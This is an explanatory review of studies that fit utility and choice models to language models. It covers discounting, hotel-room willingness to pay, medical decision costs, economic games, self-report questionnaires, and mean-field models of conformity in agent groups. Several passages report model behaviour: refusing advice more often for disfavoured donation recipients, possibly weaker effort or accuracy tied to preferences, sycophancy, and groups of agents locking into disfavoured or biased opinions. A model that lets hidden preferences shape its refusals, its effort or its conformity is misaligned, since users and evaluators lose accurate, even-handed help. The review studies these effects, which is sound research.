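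exponential: D = e^(−kn)

hyperbolic: D = 1/(1 + kn)

If an exponential and a hyperbolic discount curve both give 0.5 after one year, the exponential curve gives 0.03 after five years and the hyperbolic curve 0.17, so the choice of curve matters a great deal for long delays. GPT-4o's answers closely followed the hyperbolic curve, which also describes people better than the exponential curve does. The hyperbolic curve's error fell as MMLU scores rose, with a correlation of −0.58. Mazeika and colleagues add that the exponential curve fits larger models less well, but the correlation for its error is only 0.09, practically no trend. The main analysis excludes language models whose answers produced no consistent discount curve, so its results describe only the models that did produce one.

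### Does the order of the answers outweigh their content?

Critics soon objected that for some pairs the language model's answer depended more on the order of the outcomes than on the outcomes themselves. The paper confirms that this happens. When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it often chose "A" in both orders, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet often chose "B".

Mazeika and colleagues reply that they averaged over both orders, and that a language model forced to choose expresses indifference by always picking the same letter. Offered $3,000 or a car, GPT-4o chose "A" whichever outcome came first. When the amount was $1,000 or $10,000 instead, its choice depended on the outcomes rather than their order. Averaging over both orders also made the fitted utilities much better at predicting held-out choices for many language models.

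Order effects don't make the utilities meaningless, because averaging over both orders preserves the direction of a preference, but it doesn't preserve the size. Suppose coming first adds 4 to an outcome's log-odds of being picked, and the real difference in utility is 1. The language model then picks the better outcome 99% of the time when it comes first and 5% when it comes second. The average is 52%, which implies a difference of 0.08. If the real difference is 4, the average is 75% and the implied difference is 1.10. The second real difference is four times the first, but after averaging it looks about 13 times as large.

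The evidence for indifference is also weaker than it looks. A constant pull towards "A" would produce the same pattern with the car if the pull were larger than the difference in utility, so GPT-4o might have a real but mild preference between $3,000 and a car. Averaging would improve predictions in this case too, since it removes most of the effect of position whatever its cause.

Order effects become rarer in larger language models, so part of the rise in coherence with scale may reflect a weaker habit of answering by position rather than better-organised preferences. The objection casts doubt on the exact distances between outcomes and on exchange rates calculated from them, but not on the rankings of clearly different outcomes. Separate tests are needed to establish whether the utilities predict anything beyond answers to such questions.

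### Willingness to pay for a hotel room

Another way to handle order effects is to include position in the equation. Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) did this in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, a study of language models as travel assistants. The models chose a hotel room for a user from each of 240 pairs. The rooms differed in seven attributes taken from a 2015 survey of hotel guests in Hong Kong, and the price ranged from HK$1,600 to HK$3,200 a night. Reusens and colleagues fitted a logit model with one coefficient for each attribute and a constant for the second position.

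A language model's willingness to pay for an attribute is the attribute's coefficient divided by the price coefficient, with the minus sign dropped. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, access to the hotel club adds 19.9 to a room's utility and each extra Hong Kong dollar subtracts 0.0234, so the club is worth 19.9/0.0234, or about HK$849. The division cancels the scale of the noise, so willingness to pay is comparable across language models even though the coefficients are not. Gemini's standardised price coefficient is 11 times that of Llama 3.3 70B (−13.25 against −1.17), but its other coefficients are mostly larger too.

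| Willingness to pay (HK$) | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Hotel guests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view | 511 | 116 | 264 | 771 |
| One floor higher | 8 | 11 | 11 | 22 |
| Club access | 1,874 | 1,349 | 849 | 437 |
| Wine and beer in minibar | 325 | 304 | 165 | 226 |
| Smartphone | 1,287 | 377 | 128 | 164 |
| Free cancellation | 1,616 | 712 | 439 | 122 |

The pseudo-R², a measure of fit that is 0 for a model with only a constant and 1 for a perfect fit, was 0.63 for Llama, 0.80 for GPT-4o and 0.92 for Gemini. Reusens and colleagues calculated it on the same choices they used to fit the models, so it does not measure how well they predict new choices. With a new set of room pairs, the estimated values of the room features stayed similar for Gemini, except for the floor, and changed most for Llama.

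The position constant lets us express the order effect in money. For Llama, coming first was worth about HK$960, nearly twice as much as a harbour view. For Gemini, it was worth about HK$100. When Reusens and colleagues swapped the order of the rooms in every pair, Llama's value for the view fell from HK$511 to HK$193, while Gemini's fell only from HK$264 to HK$241. Several smaller language models were too biased towards the first option, or too erratic, for the method to give sensible values, and the main results exclude them.

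Information about the user changed the values much more. Adding three past choices in which the user took the more expensive room multiplied the value of club access by 6.4 for Llama, 8.5 for GPT-4o and 10 for Gemini. When the prompt described a business traveller whose company paid for everything, club access rose to HK$9,746 for Llama, HK$12,730 for GPT-4o and HK$92,562 for Gemini. When it described a student on a tight budget, Gemini chose the cheapest room every time, and the logit model could not be fitted.

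Such shifts are partly what a user would want, since an assistant should care less about price when someone else is paying. The enormous values arise because willingness to pay is calculated by dividing by the price coefficient, so it grows without limit as that coefficient approaches zero. No two rooms differed in price by more than HK$1,600, so the data could not directly show that a language model would pay HK$92,562 for anything. Two of Llama's values exceed HK$1,600 even without any user information. When Reusens and colleagues gave Gemini both the business description and the three expensive choices, the price coefficient became positive. This would mean that Gemini preferred to pay more, so its willingness to pay could no longer be meaningfully interpreted.

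Changes in wording are more troubling, because they should not matter to the user. Removing the original prompt's mention of the club's breakfast and evening cocktails cut the value of club access by about half for all three language models. Adding a sentence or two about beautiful boats and sunsets nearly doubled the value of the harbour view for Gemini and more than quadrupled it for GPT-4o and Llama. Some of this may be a reasonable response to new information about the room, but it also means a hotel could raise its chances of a booking by writing a longer description. Converting the prices to US dollars made less difference, though it raised GPT-4o's value for the club.

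## Whether fitted preferences predict other behaviour

The tests of utilities described so far mostly involved predicting more choices of the kind used in the fit. Someone worried about a language model's preferences usually wants to predict other behaviour, such as what diagnoses it will make, how it will split money with another agent, or whether it will work less hard for a cause it dislikes. The evidence that fitted preferences predict such behaviour is generally weaker the less the behaviour resembles the fitted choices.

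### Stated and revealed preferences

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which an analyst infers from their choices. The two often differ, partly because people report ideals but choose under constraints. The utilities that Mazeika and colleagues fitted fall somewhere in between, because they are inferred from hypothetical choices that have no consequences.

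In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) measured the gap between the principles that language models from early 2025 endorse and the choices they make in concrete cases. They wrote 23 general questions, such as whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and asked each in ten wordings. They then posed concrete cases, such as whether a self-driving car should swerve. If a model endorses a principle in nine of ten wordings and follows it in half of the cases, the deviation is 0.4. The average deviation was 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

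These figures probably overstate the inconsistency. One general question asks whether people put looks before money when choosing a partner, and the matching case begins "You are Peter" and offers him two women. A model can believe something about people in general and choose differently as Peter without contradicting itself. In *lit review stated vs revealed preferences*, the blogger lydianottingham objects to this prompt and to treating a forced choice between "she" and "he" for a nurse or an engineer as gender bias. Random variation in the answers also raises the average, because absolute differences cannot cancel out. A fairer test would compare a stated trade-off with choices that involve the same trade-off.

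### Costs in medical decisions

In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on four medical problems: heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in infants. In one prompt, a language model estimated the probability that a patient had the condition. In a separate prompt, it diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or deferred the decision. They combined the estimates and decisions in a multinomial logit model with costs for a false alarm, a missed case and a deferral. Only the ratios between these costs are identifiable.

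Suppose the penalty is 1 for a false alarm, 4 for a missed case and 0.5 for a deferral. If p is the probability that the condition is present, the expected penalty is 1 − p for diagnosing it, 4p for ruling it out and 0.5 for deferring. The expected penalty is therefore lowest for ruling the condition out when p is below 12.5%, diagnosing it when p is above 50%, and deferring in between. The table shows how many of the models' decisions agree with rules of this kind. Where the self-reported column gives a range, penalties were elicited from the model once for the whole problem and once for each case, with different results.

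| | Self-reported costs | Fitted costs | Fitted costs, true probability in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24–28% | 82% | 90% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 75% | 99% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 32–41% | 73% | 99% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55–60% | 61% | 91% |

The self-reports usually exaggerated how much worse the models treated a missed case than a false alarm. However, Yamin and colleagues estimated the fitted costs from the same decisions they used to test them, which favours the fitted costs in the comparison. Even so, the fitted costs hardly beat Llama's case-by-case self-reports. A crude baseline would also help, because some models deferred almost every time on some problems, where the rule "always defer" would do nearly as well as any fitted costs.

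Predicting the effect of an intervention is harder. Yamin and colleagues added target costs to the prompt and measured how much this reduced the total cost of the model's decisions, calculated from those costs and the true diagnoses. They forecast the reduction by assuming that the model would keep its probability estimates, replace its fitted costs with the stated ones and always choose the option with the lowest expected cost. The forecast and actual reductions had a correlation of 0.56, so the forecast accounts for about 31% of the variation.

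Replacing the stated costs with costs refitted to the decisions made after the prompt raised the correlation to 0.91. This isn't an advance forecast, because the refitted costs come from the decisions whose effect they are meant to predict. The result still helps explain why the first forecast missed. It suggests that the prompt acted mainly on the costs, but that the models adopted the stated costs imperfectly. The fitted cost ratios moved away from the target in 12.5% of settings for GPT-5 with high reasoning, in 25% with minimal reasoning, and more often still for DeepSeek R1.

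The other intervention stated the true probability of illness in the prompt. If beliefs and costs were separate, this would change only the beliefs, and the benefit could be forecast by keeping the fitted costs and correcting the probabilities. The correlation between that forecast and the actual benefit was −0.26. Refitting the costs after the prompt raised the correlation to 0.75, but this again used data from after the intervention. The models became more decisive when the prompt included a probability, as if the cost of deferring had risen. The fitted costs changed substantially even when the prompt only repeated the model's own earlier estimate.

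The fitted costs apply to a language model used with a particular form of prompt, so a hospital that measured them and later added a risk score to its case notes would have to measure them again. Random error in the reported probabilities is a smaller problem, because errors of about 10% changed the typical baseline cost ratio by at most 2.5%. A systematic difference between the probability a model reports and the one it acts on could matter much more.

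### From questionnaires to games, and between games

In a game with several rounds, a choice also depends on what the other player will do and how far ahead the agent plans. An agent that plans badly can therefore look selfish. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, estimate the preferences and the imperfections together. Apart from a constant factor, their utility is

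U = θ_m[(1 − θ_a)X + θ_a Y] − θ_eq|X − Y| + θ_env E

where X is the agent's own payoff, Y the partner's, and E an environmental outcome. The weights θ_m, θ_eq and θ_env apply to money, equality and the environment, and their sizes add up to 1. Altruism, θ_a, is the partner's share of the weight on money.

In their public goods game, each of two players receives ten tokens per round and decides how many to contribute. If each contributed token returns 0.6 to the contributor and gives 0.8 to the partner, the contributor loses 0.4 per token. An agent that cares only about the two players' money should therefore contribute if 0.8θ_a exceeds 0.4(1 − θ_a), that is, if its altruism θ_a is above one third. An agent with θ_a = 0.5 should contribute all ten tokens, and one with θ_a = 0 should contribute none.

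Real choices don't follow utility exactly, so five more parameters describe how utility turns into action. They are the precision of choice (similar to the steepness of a logit model), a discount on later rounds, the chance of ignoring later rounds altogether, a tendency to repeat the previous action, and the chance of a lapse, in which the agent picks at random. These parameters can sometimes explain the same data as the preferences. For example, a low contribution may come from low altruism or from short-sightedness, and a single scenario can't always tell them apart. Abels and colleagues therefore used 500 scenarios per game, with one to five rounds and varying returns.

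The second game was a collective-risk dilemma, in which players may lose part of what they kept if their combined contributions are too small. The third was a common-pool resource game, in which both players draw on a stock that can collapse. The players were Gemma 4, Muse Glimmer and Qwen 3.8, language models with about 30 billion weights each. Each model's partner was always a simple program whose rule the prompt disclosed. The models also completed 15 elicitation instruments, mostly established tests from behavioural economics, which involved one-off choices such as dividing money with a passive recipient or paying to retire emission permits.

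Without instructions about what to value, all three models had an altruism of about one half in the elicitation tasks but close to zero in every game. The weight on the environment was also much lower in the games. Abels and colleagues then used the preferences fitted to the elicitation tasks to predict choices in the last round of each game, where planning no longer matters. In all nine combinations of model and game, the language model earned more for itself than predicted.

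This is a serious failure of transfer, because altruism values of one half and zero imply opposite choices in the example above. It may occur because the models treat a partner who also makes decisions differently from a passive recipient, or because the wording of a game prompts them to maximise their points. The study used only one description of each game, so it cannot separate these explanations.

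Transfer between games worked better, but the evidence comes from models given personas. Abels and colleagues wrote 24 descriptions that told a model what to care about, 23 of them with definite target weights. The fitted parameters correlated with the targets at 0.92 in the collective-risk dilemma, 0.89 in the public goods game, 0.87 in the common-pool game and 0.83 in the elicitation tasks. These correlations are stronger evidence about extreme personas than about moderate ones. Target weights of one third and one half on money produced average estimates of 0.47 and 0.48 in the games. Personas meant to care only about the environment had an average environmental weight of 0.99 in the collective-risk dilemma but 0.42 in the common-pool game.

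Abels and colleagues tested prediction by applying all the parameters fitted in one game to another without refitting. They compared the results with those of an agent that had the persona's intended preferences and played optimally. The transferred parameters predicted the actual choice more often than the optimal agent did in 15 of the 18 combinations of language model, source game and target game. Parameters from the collective-risk dilemma transferred best, perhaps because it shares features with both other games. The transferred parameters also gave the actual choices a higher likelihood in every combination, but that is easy to achieve because the optimal agent puts nearly all its probability on one action, so its likelihood falls sharply whenever the language model chooses another.

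Both games used the same persona prompt, so some similarity between them would come from following instructions. The benchmark also accounts for the instructions, but unlike the transferred parameters, it does not include an estimate of how often each language model departs from the best action. Within a single game, fitted preferences predict behaviour better than the intended ones even when both versions can also fit these departures. The transfer test has no such control, so its success may come partly from the estimate of departures rather than from the preferences.

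### Advice, refusals and test scores

Games still require a choice between listed options, but much of an assistant's work does not. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) first asked five unnamed frontier language models to choose between possible donation recipients, using all 2,556 pairs of 72 recipients. The resulting ratings agreed closely with the models' direct rankings (rank correlations of 0.91 to 0.92). In separate conversations, a simulated user then asked the models for help.

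When the user asked which of two recipients to give to, the advice matched the models' own ratings, with rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. The correlations were 0.80 to 0.91 when the user wanted to divide $100,000. The first result barely tests transfer to other behaviour, since it used the same pairs and nearly the same question. Preference and advice may also share a harmless cause, such as a recipient's good reputation. The match still matters to users, who receive the model's ranking without having asked for it.

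The models often refused to advise, saying that the decision was personal or that they had to stay neutral. All five refused more often for recipients they rated lower, with rank correlations of 0.57 to 0.83. This pattern is better evidence of transfer because the original choices were not about refusing.

The results for performance were mixed. Slama and colleagues asked the models yes-or-no questions about short passages and told them that correct answers would win money for a named recipient. Two models were more accurate for recipients they preferred, one tended to be less accurate, and two showed no relationship. In the clearest case, the rank correlation was 0.64, but accuracy rose only from 88.9% to 89.5%, or about 64 more correct answers out of 9,427. A high rank correlation can therefore occur even when the effect is too small for users to notice. They found no effect on agent tasks,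 including web research and hacking challenges, but with 69 tasks and ten recipients they could easily have missed a small one.

Slama and colleagues offer two explanations, both of which fit the data. Training to be helpful may override a model's preferences when a user needs a correct answer, in which case the preferences could reappear where that training has less influence. Or the preferences may be shallow associations from the training text that affect what a model recommends and little else.

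### Promised rewards and effort

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether preferences affect effort in open-ended writing, where quality has more room to vary. They fitted utilities to the choices of seven language models using Thurstone's model, as in Utility Engineering. Most of the outcomes were numbers of lives saved, by religion, nationality or species, and the rest were political policies. The utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices, some of which were again easy, such as whether to save more or fewer members of the same group.

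The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical incidents, and translated Chinese passages. The prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. Each comparison used two entries by the same model for the same task, one written for a promised outcome from the top third of that model's ranking and one for an outcome from the bottom third. Three other language models judged which entry was better without seeing the promise.

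The entries written for preferred outcomes won 51.2% of the comparisons that had a winner, with a 95% interval of 48.7% to 53.6%. More than half of the 8,400 comparisons were ties. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage.

Other changes to the prompt did affect quality. Entries written with an appeal to make the greatest possible effort won 76.8% of comparisons against entries from the same prompt without it, and the gain was reliable in 25 of the 28 combinations. Entries won 61.2% when the prompt called the model "world-class" at the task, compared against entries from a prompt that called it "skilled". When the sponsor promised to fund something harmful, entries won only 40.5% against entries for a competition with no sponsor, even after Zhou and Ackerman removed refusals.

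Zhou and Ackerman conclude that the fitted preferences do not act as incentives, after testing several other explanations. A larger gap in utility between the two outcomes did not reliably increase the advantage. Letting the models reason before writing essays made no difference. The models could have written better essays, since the appeal for effort easily beat the standard prompt, but preferred outcomes did not beat it.

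The result may instead mean that a promise in a prompt is a weak test of preferences. The model has no reason to think that the sponsor exists or that a better essay would change who wins, and the prompt includes the instruction "Focus solely on the essay topic." Many of the less preferred outcomes, such as saving one person instead of a thousand, are also good, and a conscientious writer would do its best for either. A helpful assistant arguably should write equally well whatever the prize, so training could hide a real preference here, as it might on the reading questions.

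Zhou and Ackerman's best reply is the results with harmful promises, which show that the models do not simply ignore the sponsor's plans. But models are trained to avoid helping with harmful projects, so a half-hearted essay could be a mild form of refusal rather than a sign that the model weighs the essay's consequences.

Disbelief cannot be the whole explanation either, because the tokens in Abels and colleagues' games were just as imaginary and the models' choices still depended on them. But in a game, the payoffs are the only reason to choose one action over another, whereas an essay prompt already specifies what to write. Researchers could test whether this difference matters by letting a model choose which of two essays to write, each tied to a different outcome. If the model chose the preferred outcome but wrote both essays equally well, its preferences would guide its choices without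 affecting its effort.

So far, there is strong evidence that these utilities do not noticeably change the quality of a short piece of writing. The evidence is much weaker on whether language models have any preferences that could motivate them. An average effect as small as the one on the reading questions would have gone undetected, and Zhou and Ackerman did not test the most capable models because of the cost. Long projects, which give an agent more freedom to decide what to do and when to stop, have not been tested either.

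### When self-reports predict behaviour

Asking a model about its intentions takes less work than fitting utilities or running games, but it is useful only if the answers can be trusted. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) gave two questionnaires to 11 language models and then observed the models in four tasks. The tasks measured risk-taking in a card game, sycophancy in a test modelled on Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, honesty about confidence, and implicit bias in associating words. One questionnaire measured the Big Five, a standard set of broad personality traits. The other, based on the theory of planned behaviour, asked about one specific action, for example whether the model intended to turn over cards carefully in the card game.

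The specific questions predicted behaviour much better than the Big Five traits did. When the questionnaire and task were in the same conversation, the specific questions had an average correlation of 0.40 with behaviour on the three tasks other than implicit bias. This is within the range of 0.25 to 0.50 found in people. The best Big Five traits reached only 0.06 to 0.07 on the same three tasks. Kocielnik and colleagues then moved the questionnaire to a separate conversation.

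| Task | Correlation, same conversation | Correlation, separate conversations | Consistency of the behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

The last column shows how well behaviour in one arrangement predicts behaviour in the other under the same settings. For sycophancy it is close to zero, although the models' self-reports stayed fairly consistent (0.59). The questionnaire was therefore changing the behaviour it was meant to predict. Its versions described opposite policies, and models tended to adopt whichever policy they had just evaluated. An evaluator who asks about sycophancy and tests for it in the same conversation will find a relationship between self-reports and behaviour that doesn't hold in users' conversations, where the questionnaire is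 absent.

Implicit bias was stable, but models made more stereotyped associations in the settings where they reported a stronger intention to avoid bias. Similar reversals occur in people trying to suppress a bias.

Across all tasks, only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive correlation in separate conversations. These correlations compare each model with itself under about 54 settings, which differ in temperature, random seed, system prompt and questionnaire version, so they do not show whether a model that reports more honesty than another is more honest.

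Giving models personas did not make their self-reports better predictors of their behaviour. Kocielnik and colleagues gave the models 30 persona descriptions, which made self-reports more consistent between conversations in 75% of the combinations of model and task. However, no additional model showed a clearly positive correlation between self-reports and behaviour, and the correlation for honesty fell from 0.53 to 0.38. A company that gives its assistant a cautious persona may therefore get one that consistently describes itself as cautious but takes the same risks as before.

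## Mean-field models: from one agent's conformity to a group's behaviour

The behavioural models so far describe one language model at a time. In a group of agents, each one's answer becomes part of the prompt for the others. A slight tendency to follow the majority can then build up into unanimity, or random choices can keep breaking up the majority. Mean-field models predict which will happen. They assume each agent responds to the group's average opinion rather than to particular neighbours, which reduces the behaviour of a large group to an equation with one or two parameters.

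### The majority force

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2025) measured conformity in a minimal setting in *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale* (first released as a preprint in 2024 and published in *Science Advances* in 2026). They gave each of N copies of a language model one of two meaningless opinions, "k" or "z", with half the group holding each. At every step they picked one agent at random, showed it a list of all the other agents' opinions under random names, and asked which opinion it wanted to support. The prompt gave no reason to prefer either opinion and no instruction to agree. It also left out the agent's own current opinion and all earlier steps.

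The state of the group is its average opinion m, which is the number of agents holding the first opinion minus the number holding the second, divided by N. If 30 of 50 agents hold the first opinion, m is 0.2. De Marzo and colleagues recorded how often agents chose the first opinion at each value of m and fitted

P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1]

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. The right-hand side equals σ(2βm), so this is a logistic choice model in which an opinion's lead in the group replaces a difference in utility. The parameter β is the majority force. With β = 0, an agent ignores the others and chooses at random. When 60% of the group holds an opinion, an agent adopts it with probability 58% if β is 0.8, 62% if β is 1.2 and 77% if β is 3.

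The same equation appears in the Curie–Weiss model of a magnet, where each atom responds to the average direction of all the others and β is the inverse of the temperature. Agents and atoms may align for different reasons, but physicists have already worked out what the equation implies for a group.

### When a majority grows

If we count the first opinion as +1 and the second as −1, the average choice of an updating agent is P − (1 − P), which equals tanh(βm). The group stops drifting when the new choices have the same average as the opinions they replace:

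m* = tanh(βm*)

An even split, m* = 0, always satisfies this equation. For small m, tanh(βm) is approximately βm, so a small majority shrinks back toward an even split if β is below 1 and grows if β is above 1.

Suppose 60% of the agents hold the first opinion. With β = 0.8, updating agents choose it only 58% of the time, so the majority shrinks until the group is evenly split. With β = 1.2, they choose it 62% of the time, so the majority grows until it reaches 83% of the agents. As many agents then leave the majority as join it. This corresponds to m* = 0.66, where tanh(1.2 × 0.66) = 0.66.

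Full agreement takes a much larger β. An agent facing a nearly unanimous group still dissents with a probability of about e^(−2β), so a group of N has about Ne^(−2β) dissenters at any time. That number falls to one when

β = (ln N)/2

which is 1.96 for 50 agents and 3.45 for 1,000. Above this value, ordinary random variation soon removes the last dissenters, and the time to full agreement grows only with the logarithm of N. Below it, all the dissenters have to come round at once by coincidence, and the expected wait grows exponentially with N.

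| β | m* | Share holding the majority opinion | Dissenters among 50 | Dissenters among 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 50% | 25 | 500 |
| 1.2 | 0.66 | 83% | 8.5 | 171 |
| 2.0 | 0.96 | 98% | 1.1 | 21 |
| 3.0 | 0.99 | 99.7% | 0.1 | 2.5 |

### How well the curve fits

De Marzo and colleagues tested ten language models released in 2023 and 2024, including versions of GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3, in groups of 50. The curve fitted all of them well except GPT-3.5 Turbo, which tended to go against small majorities but followed large ones. No value of β can produce this pattern, since a negative β would make an agent oppose large majorities too. The AlphaGalileo press release *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus* quotes De Marzo as saying that all the tested models followed the same law, a statement that leaves out GPT-3.5 Turbo.

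They also simulated whole groups until each agent had updated about ten times. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo reached full agreement in all 20 simulations, and Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo in none. Llama 3 70B moved towards agreement but did not reach it in that time. This is the order we would expect from how strongly each model follows the majority.

De Marzo told Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, that a model's measured majority force, β, is enough to forecast what a group of its copies will do. That is roughly right for groups of the size in which β was measured. This is harder to achieve than a close fit, because nobody fitted β to the time the groups took to agree. However, the prediction is still for the same prompt and pair of letters used to measure β.

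### Why β from a small group does not carry over

For most of these models, the majority force weakened as the group grew, at least beyond a certain size. The models did about equally well on simple counting tasks with short and long lists, so the decline does not seem to be due to an inability to count the opinions.

Full agreement is therefore harder in a larger group, because β is lower and the value needed, (ln N)/2, is higher. The critical group size is the size at which the two are equal. De Marzo and colleagues estimated it at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. They could give only a lower bound for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because its β was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group they tried.

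Separate simulations support these estimates. The time to reach agreement rose steeply for Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o as groups approached their critical sizes, while for GPT-4 Turbo it grew slowly, as the Curie–Weiss model predicts for a strong majority force. These times are averages of only five runs, and the GPT-4 Turbo result for 1,000 agents comes from a single run. In another simulation, 150 Llama 3 70B agents repeatedly faced a new decision, and the group split whenever they failed to agree. The splitting continued until the smaller groups were stable, and one group of 25 agreed quickly.

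Suppose an evaluator measures β = 2 in a group of 20, where full agreement requires 1.50, and wants to know what 200 agents will do. Keeping β at 2, she predicts a 98% majority with a few dissenters. If β has fallen to 0.9 at that size, the group will have no lasting majority. In this example, the equation is correct at both sizes, but the forecast fails because β changes with group size. She needs to measure β in a prompt that lists 199 other agents. This takes little compute because it requires only one agent's answers to invented lists, not a simulation of the whole group.

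Critical size also rose roughly exponentially with a model's MMLU score. De Marzo and colleagues compare critical size with Dunbar's number, the estimate that people can maintain around 200 personal relationships, and conclude that the best models coordinate beyond human scale. The comparison is loose because the human figure doesn't come from people doing this task. The trend is a poor basis for forecasts about newer models, because it rests on a few models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet lay far above it.

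### Opinions that the model cares about

The choice of meaningless letters was necessary. Language models prefer "yes" to "no" so strongly that, even when the experimenters swapped the two names at random, the responses no longer followed the curve. To handle real opinions, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, added a bias h:

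P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

An agent with h = 0.2 treats an even split as if its preferred opinion were leading 60% to 40%. They fitted the two parameters for nine newer language models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemma 3 27B, on 100 pairs of opinions such as "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", again with 50 agents. The fit was good for almost all combinations.

Bias and conformity can pull in opposite directions. If most of the group holds the opinion that the model disfavours, each agent has to weigh the majority against its own preference. The steady states now satisfy m* = tanh[β(m* + h)], and when β is above 1 and h is small, two of them are stable, one for each opinion. The disfavoured majority can persist as long as the size of h is below a limit. At the limit, the curve tanh[β(m + h)] only just touches the line m, so its slope there is 1. This gives m² = 1 − 1/β, and putting that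 value back into the equation gives

h_c = √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β)

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. For β = 2, the limit is 0.27. An agent with β = 2 and h = 0.2 that sees an even split picks its favoured opinion 69% of the time. Yet a group of such agents that starts out heavily on the other side will stay there, with about 94% holding the opinion that each would tend to reject. If h is 0.3, the group returns to the favoured opinion.

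To test this limit, De Marzo and colleagues took 20 random opinion pairs for each model and ran ten simulations of each pair, starting with 95% of the agents on the disfavoured side. The predicted boundary correctly separated the pairs where that majority lasted from those where it dissolved. For Gemma 3 27B, more than 60% of all the pairs lay on the side of the boundary where such a majority can last.

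This is the best evidence that a mean-field model can predict a group's behaviour from that of its members, and it covers many opinions and models from several developers. However, the fit and the test used the same group size and prompt, and further checks show that both matter. In three of the newer models, β stayed level or rose slightly as the group grew from 20 to 500 agents, while the bias tended to shrink. The earlier study found that β fell. Even the direction of the change differs between studies, so no standard formula can correct a value from a small group.

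Five versions of the prompt, which presented the list as, for example, a survey or a group discussion, all gave the same shape of curve but somewhat different values of β and h. For some opinion pairs, the difference was enough to move the group across the boundary, so a majority that would last under one wording would dissolve under another.

Varying the sampling temperature between 0.1 and 0.5 made little difference, but if the randomness in the answers came from token sampling, a fivefold rise in temperature would have cut β to a fifth. The variation probably comes from the prompt instead, because every query shuffles the list and gives the agents new names. β would then partly describe how sensitive a model is to the layout of a list.

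Conformity also depends on who the others are. Dolan reports on a related preprint in which models that answered simple visual questions perfectly on their own gave wrong answers after seeing a group do so. They conformed more when the prompt described the group as scientists or judges than when it described the group as children or chatbots. An equation whose only variable is the size of the majority needs a different β for each kind of group to represent this.

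### Replacing the parameter with a table

In the experiments above, every agent sees the whole group. In practice, agents more often interact in turn and remember some of what happened. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied such a case with the naming game in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*. Two randomly chosen agents each say one of two words at the same time. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they differ. Each agent remembers its last five encounters, including the words both agents said, and no agent sees the whole group.

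With two words and up to five remembered encounters, an agent's memory can be in 1,365 states. Flint and colleagues presented every state to the language model and recorded the probabilities it assigned to the two words. The resulting table replaces the single parameter β. It requires no assumption about functional form, but it contains over a thousand numbers for each combination of language model and word pair, and it doesn't reduce them to a simpler description. Simulations run faster with the table because agents can draw their words from it without calling the language model. In smaller groups, these simulations closely matched runs with the actual models.

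They built tables for four models (Phi-4, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Llama 3.1) and eleven pairs of words chosen because models are known to be biased about them, such as "her" and "his". They then compared an agent's first choice, made with an empty memory, with the word on which a group of 24 finally agreed. Three things could happen:

- The group amplified a preference that single agents already had.
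- The group developed a preference although single agents had none.
- The group settled on the word that single agents initially disfavoured.

The standard naming game, in which each agent has a fixed bias, reproduces only amplification. The other two results depend on how an agent's choices change with its experience. Suppose agents with empty memories say A 60% of the time, and after a mismatch the agent that said A switches with probability 0.9, while the agent that said B switches with probability 0.4. On their next turns, these two agents say B 75% of the time on average, so B becomes more common even though agents initially favoured A. No fixed bias can describe this, and an evaluator who tests only first choices will not predict it.

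Group size also changed the outcomes. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", the probability of settling on "African" was 60% in groups of three, 72% in groups of ten, 98% in groups of 100 and practically 100% in groups of 1,000. A few chance matches early on can decide the result in a small group, but they average out in a large one, where the agents' consistent tendencies determine the result. Every combination of model and word pair that could reach agreement became deterministic above some group size, though the size ranged from two agents (Llama, "short" and "tall") to about 10,000 (QwQ-32B, "Black" and "White"). For Llama, the choice between "straight" and "gay" reversed only in groups of six or more.

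Flint and colleagues explain the deterministic outcomes with a mean-field equation for an infinitely large group:

dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i, j)

Here x_k is the share of agents whose memory is in state k, and P_k(i, j) is the probability that an agent in state i moves to state k after meeting one in state j. The first term counts agents leaving state k and the second counts those arriving. The steady states are usually full agreement on one word or the other. Sometimes only one of these is stable. When both are, the starting point determines which word the group adopts. The equation also accounts for failures to reach agreement, as in large Llama groups choosing between "less" and "more", where neither form of agreement is stable and the group stays mixed.

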